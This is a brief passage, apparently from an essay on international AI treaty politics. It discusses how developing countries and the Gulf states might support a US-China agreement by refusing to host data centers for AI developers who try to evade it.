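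Developing countries make up about two-thirds of the UN's members, so they can pass resolutions in the General Assembly, but these don't bind the United States, China or any AI company. Their support would matter more once Washington and Beijing had negotiated a treaty, since both would want other countries to refuse to host data centers for developers trying to evade it. The Gulf states' support would matter most, because they could host a very large training run.
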